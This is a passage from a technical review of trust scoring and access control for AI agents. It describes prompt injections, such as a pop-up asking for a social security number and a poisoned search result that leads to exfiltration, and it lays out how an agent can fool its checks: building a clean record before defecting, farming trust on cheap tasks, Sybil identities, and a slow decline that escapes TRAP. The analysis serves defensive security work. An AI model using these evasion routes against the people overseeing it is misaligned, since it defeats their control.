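The criteria for raising trust are sensible, but they are weakest against a well-designed attack. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to buy a tablet at the lowest price with any available discount. A pop-up on the shop's page offers 90% off in return for the user's social security number. The pop-up is relevant to the task, and the log connects it to the task because the agent opened the page to look for discounts. It would therefore meet two of the three conditions, and the decision to raise trust would depend on whether the verifier recognised the offer as unsafe. A fixed rule can hardly make that judgement, because it depends on what the offer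 means, so in practice the verifier needs a model.

Using one number for both trust and sensitivity also causes problems when data is both confidential and untrusted, such as a stranger's email about a medical condition. In SAFEFLOW, a low number would protect the stranger's privacy but let the agent act on the text, while a high number would do the reverse. FIDES and APPA avoid this by labeling the two properties separately.

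### Judging influence after the run

A model's judgement is less dangerous when no permission depends on it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint. After the agent has acted, NeuroTaint searches the log for untrusted text that influenced a sensitive call. This is too late to stop an email from going out, but it can help an auditor explain why the agent sent it.

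NeuroTaint first builds a graph of where each piece of text came from, including text that the agent stored in one session and retrieved in another. It then compares the untrusted text with the arguments of the sensitive call, starting with the cheapest test:

1. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source text.
2. It looks for shared sequences of characters.
3. It compares the meaning of the two texts by turning each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring how close the lists are.
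4. It repeats that comparison with short pieces of the source, in case one malicious paragraph sits in a long page.

These tests fail when an attacker changes what the agent does without leaving any of the attacker's text in the call. For example, a poisoned search result might tell the agent to submit its research to an outside server, and the call would then contain the research but not the instruction. NeuroTaint replaces the search result with a neutral sentence, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a model whether the agent would still have made the call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports the search result as a cause. The answer is a prediction of what the agent would have done, and its confidence score is the model's own estimate.

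Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted text influenced a sensitive call. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of real cases found, and F1 combines the two into one score.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | | | 0.522 |

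NeuroTaint's figures imply that it detected about 187 of the 200 real cases and raised about 16 false alarms. That is a strong result, but the comparison with FIDES is much weaker evidence. Raising an alarm in all 400 scenarios would give an F1 of 0.667, higher than the score for FIDES. FIDES is meant to block calls during a run, but Cai and colleagues used it to detect influence in a benchmark they designed around cases it handles badly.

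They also report that FIDES misses attacks in which a search result changes the agent's choice of tool. This is hard to reconcile with Costa and colleagues' description of FIDES, in which reading the search result would make the context untrusted and so block any consequential call. The version in the comparison seems to have relied mainly on known paths between tools. The gap in scores therefore doesn't show that a model's judgement is better than propagation for deciding what to allow.

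NeuroTaint's precision suggests it could be useful alongside propagation. An auditor can use FIDES to see that a web page might have influenced a report, and NeuroTaint to estimate whether it did. An administrator could use those estimates to find rules that block too much and change them between runs.

### Policies written for each task

A language model can also write the rules without assigning the labels. In Conseca (Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian, 2025) and Progent (Tianneng Shi and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy for that task. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the policy.

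If the user asks for a refund to Bob, the policy could permit one payment to Bob's account and no others. If a note told the agent to pay Eve, that payment would fail the check, and nobody would have to list every legitimate payee in advance. The same method solves the GitLab problem, because the GitLab tool can keep its label while the policy permits commenting only when the request requires it.

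This makes the adaptive part easier to audit, because the model's judgement is written down as a short policy that the system can store and a person can read before the agent acts. Anyone with the policy and the proposed call can then work out the verdict. An auditor still can't know in advance what policy the model will write for a new request, and the policy may be wrong. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in an attached invoice, the request doesn't name the recipient, so the policy must either allow payment to any account or take the account from the invoice.

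Conseca and Progent differ in what the model may read. Conseca gives its model only the user's request and other context that the system already trusts, so a malicious email can't affect the policy. But the policy also can't reflect anything the agent discovers along the way. As Wang and colleagues describe, Progent can update its policy after a tool returns a result. This helps when the right next step depends on that result, but it also gives the result's author a chance to influence the policy.

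### Can an attacker mislead the labeller?

A model has to read a message to label it, and an attacker may have written that message. The stranger's newsletter could contain a second hidden paragraph, addressed to the labeller, claiming that the company's IT department has approved the message. Ji and colleagues cite earlier attacks that fooled trained detectors with specially optimised text, and others that took over the defending model along with the agent. Their own experiment with o1 did not test this danger, because nobody had written the tool descriptions to deceive the model.

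Accuracy on benign text is also a poor guide to security because an attacker can keep trying. If a labeller wrongly trusted 5% of malicious messages and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 20 messages would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Taking away the labeller's tools and limiting its answers to "trusted" or "untrusted" prevents it from doing other harm, but the attacker needs only a false "trusted" label.

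One reply is to show the labeller only metadata (facts about the message, not its text). This works if the attacker can't control the metadata. An attacker may write subject lines, file names and tool descriptions, so they don't qualify. The attacker can't control a verified sender address or a tool's hash, but a fixed rule can usually handle those without a model. A model is more useful when its input is trusted but hard to reduce to a rule, such as the user's request in Conseca.

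Another reply is to let the model tighten labels but never loosen them. Suppose the mail server labels each message by its sender, and the model can only change "trusted" to "untrusted". The model could catch hidden text in a newsletter that the manager has forwarded, or a strange request from the manager's stolen account. If an attacker fools the model, the message keeps the label the mail server gave it, so the company is no less secure than without the model.

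The protection depends on the starting label. If an administrator labels the whole inbox "trusted" and relies on the model to tighten the labels on bad messages, every message it misses can control the assistant. If the whole inbox starts as "untrusted", the model has nothing left to tighten and can't mark the manager's invitation as trusted. It also can't do this for a client's genuine invitation under the sender rule. Both changes require loosening a label, which is where a misled model does the most damage.

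An attacker might also trick the model into tightening a label needlessly, so that a real meeting never reaches the calendar. That is a nuisance, but it exposes no data. When the model can only tighten labels, an auditor can't predict every refusal, but can use the fixed labels and rules to work out the most the system could permit for any given sequence of messages and calls, whatever the model answers.

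## How is trust computed from an agent's past behaviour?

A trust score is calculated from an agent's record, such as how many tasks it has completed and how often it has broken a rule, whereas a language model labels a message based on the message itself. Calculating the score doesn't require a language model, although one may supply some of the events used in the calculation.

### Where trust scores come from

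Online marketplaces needed a way to rate sellers whom buyers had never met. In 2002, Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed the Beta reputation system, which estimates how likely a seller is to behave well next time. After r good transactions and s bad ones, the estimate is (r + 1) / (r + s + 2). A newcomer starts at 1/2, and eight good transactions in a row raise that to 9/10. The formula is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Adding 1 to each count stops the estimate from jumping to 100% after a single good transaction.

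Risk-adaptive access control, which researchers developed for US defence and intelligence agencies in the 2000s, weighs the risk of each request against the need for it. A medic might get a file in an emergency that they couldn't open on an ordinary day. The requester's history can be one input to the risk estimate.

Before zero-trust architecture emerged in about 2010, companies usually trusted any device inside their own network, so an intruder who got in could go almost anywhere. Under zero trust, the system checks every request afresh, even from devices inside the network. Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, apply the zero-trust slogan, "never trust, always verify", to AI agents. They argue that coarse, static permissions are inadequate for agents that exist briefly and delegate work to one another. A trust score is compatible with the slogan if the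 system looks up the score at each request and the score can fall between requests.

### SAFEFLOW's Beta score

SAFEFLOW applies the Beta calculation to agents. Its verifier uses the resulting score when deciding whether to move a participant to a lower, more trusted level. The participants include the user, the planning model and the environment, meaning the tools and websites the model deals with. In their experiments, Li and colleagues started the planning model at level 2 and the user and environment at level 3.

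A participant may earn a promotion when it needs information that its current level hides. The calculation has five steps:

1. Start with α = 1 and β = 1, which is the newcomer's score of 1/2.
2. Give each of the participant's last 100 operations a weight of c·exp(−k·level), where "level" is the level of the information involved, and c and k are positive constants.
3. Add the weight to α if the operation was clean, or to β if it was a violation.
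4. Divide α by α + β to get the score.
5. If the score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.98, lower the participant's level by one.

Sensitive information has a low level, so operations on it carry more weight. These examples give every operation the same weight:

| Recent operations | Weight of each | α / (α + β) | Promotion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 clean | 1 | 49/50 = 0.9800 | no |
| 49 clean | 1 | 50/51 = 0.9804 | yes |
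| 99 clean, 1 violation | 1 | 100/102 = 0.9804 | yes |
| 98 clean, 2 violations | 1 | 99/102 = 0.9706 | no |
| 100 clean | 0.1 | 11/12 = 0.9167 | no |

A participant with a perfect record can be promoted only if the total weight of its clean operations exceeds 48. The window holds 100 operations, so their average weight must exceed 0.48. If c and k are both 1, an operation on level 2 information has a weight of about 0.14, and a participant that handles only such information can never be promoted. If c is 400 instead, one clean operation is enough. Li and colleagues give the starting values and the window they used but not c or k, so readers can't tell from the paper how hard promotion was.

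A single violation is enough to demote a participant. Its level becomes one more than the level of the information it mishandled, so it can no longer see information at that level. A planning model at level 2 that mishandles level 2 data drops to level 3, but if it mishandles nearly public data at level 5, it drops to level 6. The rule follows from the principle that whoever can't handle a level safely must lose access to it. However, it makes the penalty largest for the least sensitive data, which is the reverse of how the trust score weights violations.

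A demotion may not last long either. As the table shows, 99 clean operations and one violation still give a score above 0.98 with unit weights. A planning model with that record would qualify for promotion again as soon as it needed the information it had just lost access to. A second violation would keep it demoted until the older violation left the window.

SAFEFLOW uses one level for both confidentiality and integrity, so a promotion raises both. If the planning model rises from level 2 to level 1, it can see more sensitive data, and whatever it writes inherits level 1, so other participants at that level may act on it without a further check. However, an agent that has never leaked a secret can still be easy to deceive. The same rule applies to the environment. With unit weights, a shopping site could rise from level 3 to level 2 after 49 harmless operations, and the planning model could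 then act on the site's text without asking the verifier.

Li and colleagues' experiments don't show whether the trust score helps, because all three tests compared models only with and without the whole SAFEFLOW system, including the verifier that checks each piece of information. One test ran ten models on 332 scenarios with deceptive web pages, apps and system messages. The models took unsafe actions in 56.3% to 78.9% of cases without SAFEFLOW and in 0% with it. Li and colleagues don't report how often a participant's level changed. Each scenario is also a self-contained task, so a participant would have little history unless its record carried over from one scenario to the next.

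### Microsoft's score from 0 to 1000

In April, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source security software for agents. It includes behavioural trust scoring to defend against identity abuse, and scores that decay over time as part of its defence against rogue agents.

Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification, gives each new agent a score of 500 out of 1000. An agent is "untrusted" below 300, "probationary" from 300, "standard" from 500, "trusted" from 700 and a "verified partner" from 900. The total combines five dimensions, and Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial, lists where the evidence for each comes from:

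| Dimension | Weight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 0.25 | Results of policy checks |
| Security posture | 0.25 | Whether the agent stays within its boundaries |
| Output quality | 0.20 | Whether the recipient accepts the work |
| Resource efficiency | 0.15 | Use of tokens and computing time against a budget |
| Collaboration health | 0.15 | Success in connecting with other agents |

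The last three dimensions carry half of the weight, and they measure performance more than security. An agent that wastes computing time can therefore lose permission to send email, and one that does good work can partly make up for breaking rules.

Each piece of evidence arrives as a signal between 0 (bad) and 1 (good). It changes the dimension by a moving average with a factor of 0.1. On the scale from 0 to 1000, the calculation is:

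new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × (1000 × signal)

Suppose an agent scores 900 on every dimension and breaks a policy. The compliance signal is 0, so the compliance score falls from 900 to 810. Compliance has a weight of 0.25, so the total falls by 0.25 × 90 = 22.5 points, to 877.5. The agent leaves the top tier, but seven good compliance signals bring the compliance score back above 900.

A violation's effect on the moving average fades quickly, because each new signal shrinks the effect of earlier ones by 10%. After 22 more signals, less than a tenth of it remains. SAFEFLOW instead counts a violation in full until it leaves the window of 100 operations. The weights also limit how much a single dimension can change the total. If the same agent broke a policy every time, its compliance would approach 0, but its total would never fall below 675.

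### Separate penalties

A violation can also lower a score directly. Under the same specification, a "trust event" subtracts severity × 100 points, where severity runs from 0 (minor) to 1 (critical). A violation of severity 0.5 lowers the agent's score by 50 points, more than twice the 22.5 above.

Agents that have worked with the offender lose points too. In the tutorial, a direct neighbour loses 7.5 points when the offender loses 50. The formula gives that figure for two agents with at least 100 interactions, but the tutorial's example records only two, for which the neighbour should lose less than one point. Trust, though, doesn't spread automatically under Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a companion draft. An agent that trusts a second agent doesn't automatically trust the agents that the second one trusts.

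Whether one violation triggers both reductions depends on how a developer connects the parts. The Agent Governance Toolkit's *agentmesh 3.7.0*, a version written in Rust, stores the moving-average score and the event score separately. It also does not use the five weights, and instead takes a plain average of the dimensions that have received a signal. The violation that lowered the score by 22.5 points would lower it by 18 in this version if all five dimensions had signals, and by 45 if only two did.

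Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* describes another calculation, which weights four dimensions: compliance (0.35), task success (0.25), normal behaviour (0.25) and identity (0.15). A policy violation takes 50 points off compliance, which lowers the total by 17.5. A failed task takes 100 points off task success, which lowers the total by 25. An agent therefore loses more trust by failing a task than by violating a policy.

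The package page for AgentMesh, the toolkit's identity and trust component, instead describes adding fixed points after a task: 10 for compliance, 5 for success and 3 for no violations, which raises an agent from 820 to 838. The moving average in the specification would add about 8 points if all the agent's dimensions stood at 820, because a successful task sends signals to only two of them.

### Idle agents and delegated agents

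Microsoft's trust scores fall while an agent is idle, so an agent that has been silent since last week gradually becomes untrusted. In *Agent Governance Toolkit*, the Microsoft employee mosiddi (2026) explains that trust should require "ongoing demonstration". This makes some sense, because an agent's software or surroundings may have changed since anyone last saw it behave well.

Microsoft's documents give different rates at which an idle agent's trust score falls. Suppose an agent with a score of 720 stops working. Under the identity specification, it loses 2 points an hour, so its score is 600 after a 60-hour weekend and reaches the minimum of 100 in about 13 days. Under the calibration guide, it loses nothing for a week and then 2 points a day, so its score is still 720 after the weekend and 674 after a month.

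The faster rate penalises agents that rarely work. A warehouse agent that orders stock once a night would lose about 48 points between runs. A positive signal adds 5 points by default, so the agent would need ten every night to keep its score level. A company would probably have to change the setting for such an agent, even though it behaves predictably.

An agent can also delegate work to a child agent. The child can receive only capabilities that the parent has, and it inherits the parent's human sponsor, the person accountable for both. The parent can set a ceiling on the child's score, which can't exceed the parent's own ceiling. Microsoft intends this to prevent trust washing, in which an agent with a poor score creates a child with a better one. But the rule uses the parent's ceiling instead of its current score, so a parent that has fallen to 350 and has no ceiling could apparently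 create a child that starts at the default of 500. The calibration guide avoids this by starting the child at 0.7 times the parent's score, which would be 245.

### Privilege rings

Processors use privilege rings to keep ordinary programs away from the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), another draft, applies the idea to agents, with a score from 0 to 1:

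| Ring | Actions | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Administration | None is high enough, and a human engineer must attest to the action |
| 1 | Irreversible actions | Above 0.95, plus consensus |
| 2 | Reversible actions | Above 0.60 |
| 3 | Reading only | Any |

The score determines the agent's ring, but the ring an action requires depends on the action's fixed attributes. Someone must decide in advance whether the action is reversible, read-only or administrative. If that person marks a payment as reversible by mistake, an agent needs a score of only 0.60 to make it, however carefully the system calculates the score.

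If one divides the 0 to 1000 score by 1000, a new inbox assistant has 0.50 and belongs in Ring 3. It can read the manager's invitation, but it can't create a calendar event, which is reversible and requires Ring 2, or send a reply, which is irreversible and requires Ring 1.

The assistant can also request a temporary promotion, which lasts five minutes by default and at most an hour. A score of 0.50 is enough for temporary access to Ring 2, so the new assistant could enter the meeting after all. For Ring 1, it would need a score of 0.85 and an attestation from its sponsor. The time limit reduces the damage a mistaken promotion can do, whereas a mistaken fixed label stays in place until somebody changes it.

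### Where Microsoft's documents disagree

The same score has different consequences in different documents:

| Document | Where a new agent starts | What 450 means |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's identity specification | 500 | Probationary |
| Microsoft's calibration guide | 600 with a verified sponsor, 450 without a sponsor, 200 if found unregistered | Probationary, read-only |
| Microsoft's tutorial | 500 | Standard |
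| mosiddi's post | Ring 3 | Ring 2, standard tools |
| Microsoft's hypervisor specification | Ring 3 | Ring 3, read-only |

In mosiddi's post, Ring 3 is for scores below 400, so an agent that starts at the default of 500 would begin in Ring 2, not Ring 3. An agent with a score of 900 gets Ring 0, with full system access and the power to modify policies. The hypervisor specification never grants Ring 0 based on a score. This is the most serious disagreement, because an agent that could earn the right to rewrite its own rules would no longer be under mandatory access control.

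The documents also set different requirements for email. The calibration guide suggests a minimum score of 700 for sending email in regulated industries, 600 for most companies and 400 for internal tools. An assistant with a score of 800 meets all three minimums, but under the hypervisor's rule for assigning rings it couldn't send any email, because it would need more than 0.95.

Some of this is normal for early-stage software. Microsoft marks the specifications as drafts, and companies can change the thresholds. But an auditor who finds a score of 450 in a log can't tell what that score let the agent do without knowing which version and settings the company used at the time.

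A failed lookup can also change a decision. Under the identity specification, developers should deny access whenever a check fails, but the system returns the default of 500 if it can't retrieve a trust score. An agent whose score had fallen to 120 would count as "standard" until the lookup worked again.

### Responding to a compromised agent

A trust score computed from an agent's past behaviour can fall without anyone intervening. If the agent instead has the fixed label "trusted" and an attacker takes it over at midnight, the attacker may keep access to everything the label permits until someone arrives in the morning.

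How fast trust falls depends on the design. SAFEFLOW demotes a participant after one violation. With Microsoft's moving average, an agent that starts at 900 on every dimension would need 11 violations, each counted against both compliance and security, to fall below 600. Under the calibration guide's middle setting, it would then lose email access. Four separate penalties of the highest severity would have the same effect. The moving average alone is too slow for a serious breach, because an attacker may need only one email to steal a mailbox.

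Microsoft's behaviour monitor can quarantine an agent without waiting for the score. It does so after more than 100 tool calls in a minute, 20 failures in a row or 10 attempts to use a capability that the agent lacks. This quarantine ends automatically after 15 minutes, whereas the calibration guide requires a person to reinstate the agent. The hypervisor's reference implementation records quarantines but doesn't yet enforce them.

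The toolkit also looks for sudden changes in what an agent does. It compares the agent's actions in the last hour with those of the last 30 days, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is an action's share of the recent total, q is its share of the earlier total, and the sum covers all kinds of action. D is 0 if nothing has changed, and the system raises an alert above 0.5. Suppose that 90% of an assistant's actions are normally reading mail and 10% are sending it. In the last hour, the split has been half and half:

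D = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.51

This is just enough for an alert. If sending had risen to only 40%, D would be about 0.31 and the system would not raise an alert. The calculation counts kinds of action, not recipients, so it treats an email to an attacker like any other email. The behaviour that triggers an alert may also be harmless, for example if the user has asked the assistant to send out party invitations. Huang and colleagues say that distinguishing legitimate adaptation from compromise is a challenge for anyone who models agents' behaviour.

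### Admitting agents that nobody has vetted

Under SEAgent's fixed labels, an unverified travel planner can never get a booking made, however many harmless requests it has handled. A trust score based on past behaviour lets the planner start with limited permissions and gain more. A company that deals with new agents every day may have no other practical option, because it can't inspect each one by hand.

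The starting permissions still depend on some vetting. Under the calibration guide, an agent with a registered identity and a verified sponsor starts at 600, which is enough to send email under the middle setting. Verifying the sponsor establishes who is accountable for the agent, but doesn't necessarily involve reviewing its code. The companion specification is stricter about communication between agents. By default, an agent needs a score of 700 before another agent trusts it, so a newcomer with 500 can communicate only in a restricted way. The other agent must also get the score from a central registry, because a newcomer could report a false one.

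A new agent may need only a short record to reach 700. Under the identity specification's weights, 21 successful tasks in a row would be enough if the other three dimensions stayed at 500. In the Rust version, five would be enough if each produced one good signal for compliance and one for output quality, because the plain average leaves out dimensions without signals. A busy agent could do that in minutes. The calibration guide slows this by limiting gains to 50 points a day and requiring seven days of observation before an agent moves up a tier.

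A single number also can't distinguish a newcomer from an agent with a mixed record. In the Beta system, an agent with no history has a score of 1/2, and so does an agent with 50 good operations and 50 violations. Their values of α and β differ, but a rule that uses only the score treats the two agents alike. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a proposal for an internet protocol, keeps some of this information by giving an agent both a trust tier, which a governance platform assigns at registration, and a separate score for its behaviour at run time.

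## When does a good record mislead?

A trust score is useful only if an agent keeps behaving as it has so far. A short record is weak evidence that it will, even for an honest agent, and an attacker can build a clean record on purpose.

### What 100 clean operations prove

Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability p each time it acts, and every action is independent of the others. The chance of n actions in a row without a violation is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest violation rate still compatible with a clean record is the p that makes this chance 5%:

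(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean operations, the true violation rate could therefore be as high as 3%. At that rate, an assistant that sends 50 emails a day would send one or two improper ones daily. SAFEFLOW uses a window of 100 operations, so it can never rule out a 3% rate, even for an agent with no recorded violations. An agent would need about 3,000 clean operations to lower the upper limit to 0.1%.

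The bound is too optimistic when the actions aren't independent. Suppose the assistant has handled 100 messages from colleagues and none from an attacker. Its record doesn't show how often it obeys an injection, and the rate could be 100%. The attacker chooses when to send the first injection and may well wait until the assistant has permissions worth exploiting.

If the attacker controls the agent itself, the record is even weaker evidence. A malicious agent waiting for a better opportunity will usually produce 100 clean operations, just as an honest one will, so the record shouldn't change anyone's estimate of which kind they have.

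A good record can also mislead when the task changes. A hundred correct calendar entries are poor evidence that an agent will handle payments correctly. If those entries were nearly identical, they are poor evidence even that it will handle an unusual calendar entry correctly.

### Behaving well and then defecting

The person behind postmark-mcp released clean versions before adding the backdoor. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when this strategy is profitable. In the model, a better and longer record brings an agent more business. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes part of the money it handles, then continues with a damaged reputation or starts again with a new one.

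In a simplified example, an agent handles $10,000 of customers' money each month for a 5% fee, and its owner values each month's income at 90% of the previous month's. If business stays the same, all the fees from now on are worth $500 / (1 − 0.9) = $5,000 today. Stealing one month's money brings in $10,000, which is $5,000 more. If a better reputation then doubles the agent's business, the advantage of stealing doubles to $10,000.

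A more patient owner would make the opposite choice. If the owner values next month's income at 98% of this month's, the same fees are worth $25,000, and a better reputation makes honesty more attractive. Gatta and colleagues prove that either effect can dominate, and they give conditions under which the temptation to cheat grows with reputation. The result is theoretical and assumes an agent that maximises profit, so it fits a dishonest owner better than an ordinary assistant compromised by a prompt injection.

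They also show that, other things being equal, misconduct is more attractive when the agent keeps more of its reputation afterwards. Gentle penalties therefore deter misconduct less. Under Microsoft's moving average, for example, an agent that stole but escaped quarantine would keep almost all of its standing. In Sirur and Muller's simulations, reported in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, attackers also did better when news of their behaviour spread slowly, because they could commit further bad acts before others heard of the first.

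One response is to require a deposit that the owner loses after misconduct. A $6,000 deposit would reduce the gain from the theft in the example to $4,000, which is less than the future fees. But Gatta and colleagues point out that a deposit also ties up an honest owner's money, which makes honest work less profitable.

### Earning trust on cheap tasks

An attacker can also earn trust on easy tasks and spend it on valuable ones. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied this in a system that sends each task to the agent with the highest score for the skill required. Many agents have only a short record for any one skill, so the system borrows evidence from related skills. With note-taking as the related skill, the score for phone tasks is:

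score = (β × B × note score + n × phone score) / (β × B + n)

Here B is the number of note-taking tasks the agent has done, n is the number of phone tasks, and β is the weight of borrowed evidence, which Xia and Wang set at 0.1. If the agent has never done a phone task, n is 0, so β and B cancel and the phone score equals the note score. An agent that has done only one note-taking task, with a perfect score, therefore also gets a perfect phone score.

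Xia and Wang added such an attacker to published results from 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark that uses everyday apps. The system began sending phone tasks to the attacker, which couldn't do them. The gap between the chosen agent's ability and the best agent's rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Limiting the number of note-taking tasks didn't help, because the attacker needs only one such task.

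The only defence that worked was to ignore an agent's record on other tasks until it had a direct record on phone tasks. This reduced the attacker's benefit to 0, but an attacker can get around it by attempting one phone task and failing. Under the formula, 24 perfect notes and one failed phone task give a score of 2.4/3.4, or 0.71, and 100 perfect notes raise that to 0.91. Once an attacker does this, a limit on note-taking tasks becomes useful again.

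The attack takes so little work because of this particular formula. The Beta system adds 1 to each count, so a single borrowed success with a weight of 0.1 would give a newcomer a score of only 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, and the attacker would have to do many more tasks. But a single trust score for everything an agent does has the same basic weakness in a cruder form, since it treats all tasks as one skill.

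### New names and replaced models

An agent can discard a bad record by taking a new identity. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) calls this the change of identities problem: reputation models assume that identities last, but a cheat has a strong incentive to register again. Under Microsoft's identity specification, newcomers start at 500, so an agent that has fallen to 300 would gain 200 points by registering again. Starting newcomers at the lowest score would remove the gain, but it would also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

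Someone who can easily create one new identity can usually create hundreds and have them recommend one another. This is called a Sybil attack. Xia and Wang cite a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation formula that treats all participants symmetrically can be immune to this attack.

ERC-8004 is a public system of agent registries on three blockchains, where anyone can register an agent and clients can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines all the feedback left there from the system's launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

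| Blockchain | Median cost of manipulating a reputation | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $0.055 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | $0.0042 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | $0.0027 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Some of the flagged reviewers may be innocent, but good ratings are so cheap that they are hardly evidence of anything. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that, in the same study, one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 on every chain.

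The usual defense is to link identities to the people or companies behind them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers many identities to vouch for it. If the system can trace them all to one owner, it can ignore their endorsements. The same link would stop an owner from escaping a bad record by registering again.

The opposite problem arises when an agent changes but keeps its name. If an operator replaces the agent's language model, rewrites its instructions or gives it a new tool, the changed agent keeps the score earned by the old version. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't directly address replaced code.

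*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording which model, configuration and operating conditions each piece of evidence depends on. When the operator replaces the model, the system could then identify the evidence that no longer applies. This is the same idea as withdrawing a tool's label when its hash changes, and it has a similar drawback. An agent that gets a new model every month may never complete 3,000 clean operations with the same model. If an outside supplier hosts the model, the operator may not know it has changed.

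### Slow promotion and immediate restriction

Since trust is easy to earn falsely, a cautious designer might grant authority slowly and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested such a rule, the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP). It begins with a readiness score, calculated from three values between 0 and 1:

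readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The score supports one of six levels of authority. Level 0 is for scores below 0.20, and the higher levels begin at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. At each interval, TRAP applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, the agent drops immediately to the level its score now supports, unless it is already lower.
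2. If the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level, TRAP counts one step towards promotion. After three such intervals in a row, the agent rises by one level.
3. Otherwise, the level stays the same and the count returns to zero.

Suppose the score of an agent at level 3 falls from 0.52 to 0.22. If it falls all at once, the drop of 0.30 triggers the first rule and the agent goes straight to level 1. If it falls by 0.03 in each of ten intervals, no single drop exceeds 0.10, so the third rule applies every time and the agent stays at level 3. In TRAP, only a sudden drop in the score can lower an agent's level, however low the score is.

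Shihab and colleagues measured the effect on 100 simulated traces of 100 intervals each. Trust and stability fell at interval 40 while risk rose, and recovery began at interval 60. They compared TRAP with several other policies on the same traces, including a symmetric one that needs three readings in a row to lower a level as well as to raise it. An agent has excess authority when its level is higher than its current score supports. The table gives the average number of intervals with excess authority, out of the 20 between decline and recovery:

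| Policy | Sudden decline | Over 5 intervals | Over 10 intervals | Over 20 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level never changes | 19.85 | 19.05 | 17.89 | 15.41 |
| Symmetric | 9.79 | 10.12 | 10.28 | 9.85 |
| TRAP | 0.81 | 18.92 | 18.15 | 15.89 |

TRAP is by far the best policy for a sudden decline, but for a gradual one it is about as bad as never changing the level. When the decline took five intervals, TRAP lowered the level on only four of the 100 traces, those where random variation had produced a single drop of more than 0.10. When the decline took ten or twenty intervals, it never did. Its figure for the longest decline is smaller only because the score takes longer to fall below what the level requires.

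The symmetric policy acts on how low the score is, so the speed of the decline makes little difference. It leaves excess authority in place for about ten intervals because it removes each level only after three low readings, and scores less than 0.05 below the level's lower edge don't count as low.

TRAP also restores authority faster. After a sudden decline, its first promotion came 10.7 intervals into the recovery on average, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric policy. But on average, 55.5% of TRAP's promotions during recovery came while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric policy.

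The obvious fix is to add a level-based rule, which lowers the level whenever the score stays below the minimum for that level. In the gradual-decline example, the score falls below 0.50 at the first step, so this rule could act within a few intervals. Shihab and colleagues suggest combining it with the sudden-drop rule but haven't tested the combination.

### Same condition, different authority

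Under TRAP, an agent's level depends on its history as well as its present condition. In the example, the agent that declined suddenly is at level 1 and the one that declined slowly is at level 3, though both have a score of 0.22. If nothing changes, both will stay at those levels, because the first needs a score of 0.40 to be promoted and only a sudden drop can demote the second.

Shihab and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment that measured this path dependence by constructing different histories that ended in exactly the same condition. In one such condition, trust was 0.68, stability was 0.76 and risk was 0.16, which gives a score of 0.536. One agent reached that condition at level 0 and another at level 3. The spread was three levels in all 50 conditions tested.

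If both agents stayed at a score of 0.536, the lower-level one would rise to level 2 after six intervals under the published rule, closing part of the gap. It would stop there because promotion to level 3 requires 0.55, while the other agent would keep level 3 with the same score.

Some dependence on history is intentional, since an agent that has recently misbehaved should have to prove itself again. Giving an agent more authority because it deteriorated slowly is harder to justify. Shihab and colleagues suggest letting a level carried over from the past decay while conditions are stable, but they haven't tested this either.

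All these results come from randomly generated values for trust, stability and risk, not from real agents. The levels have no permissions attached, so the experiment counts intervals of excess authority but does not measure harm. However, the weakness against gradual decline follows directly from the rule and would affect any agent whose score fell slowly enough. An attacker who knew the rule could arrange such a decline.

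### How agents come to trust one another

Language models also judge other agents when nobody has given them a trust score. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this with a game in which checking a teammate's work costs money.

Four players need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each can solve one puzzle and sees who has endorsed answers to the others, but not the answers themselves. A player may pay one of four coins to check another puzzle, or may volunteer a complete password. A wrong password kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates a player at random. Survivors of a successful escape keep their remaining coins. Three of the players are copies of the model under test, and the fourth is a script whose reliability Chen controls.

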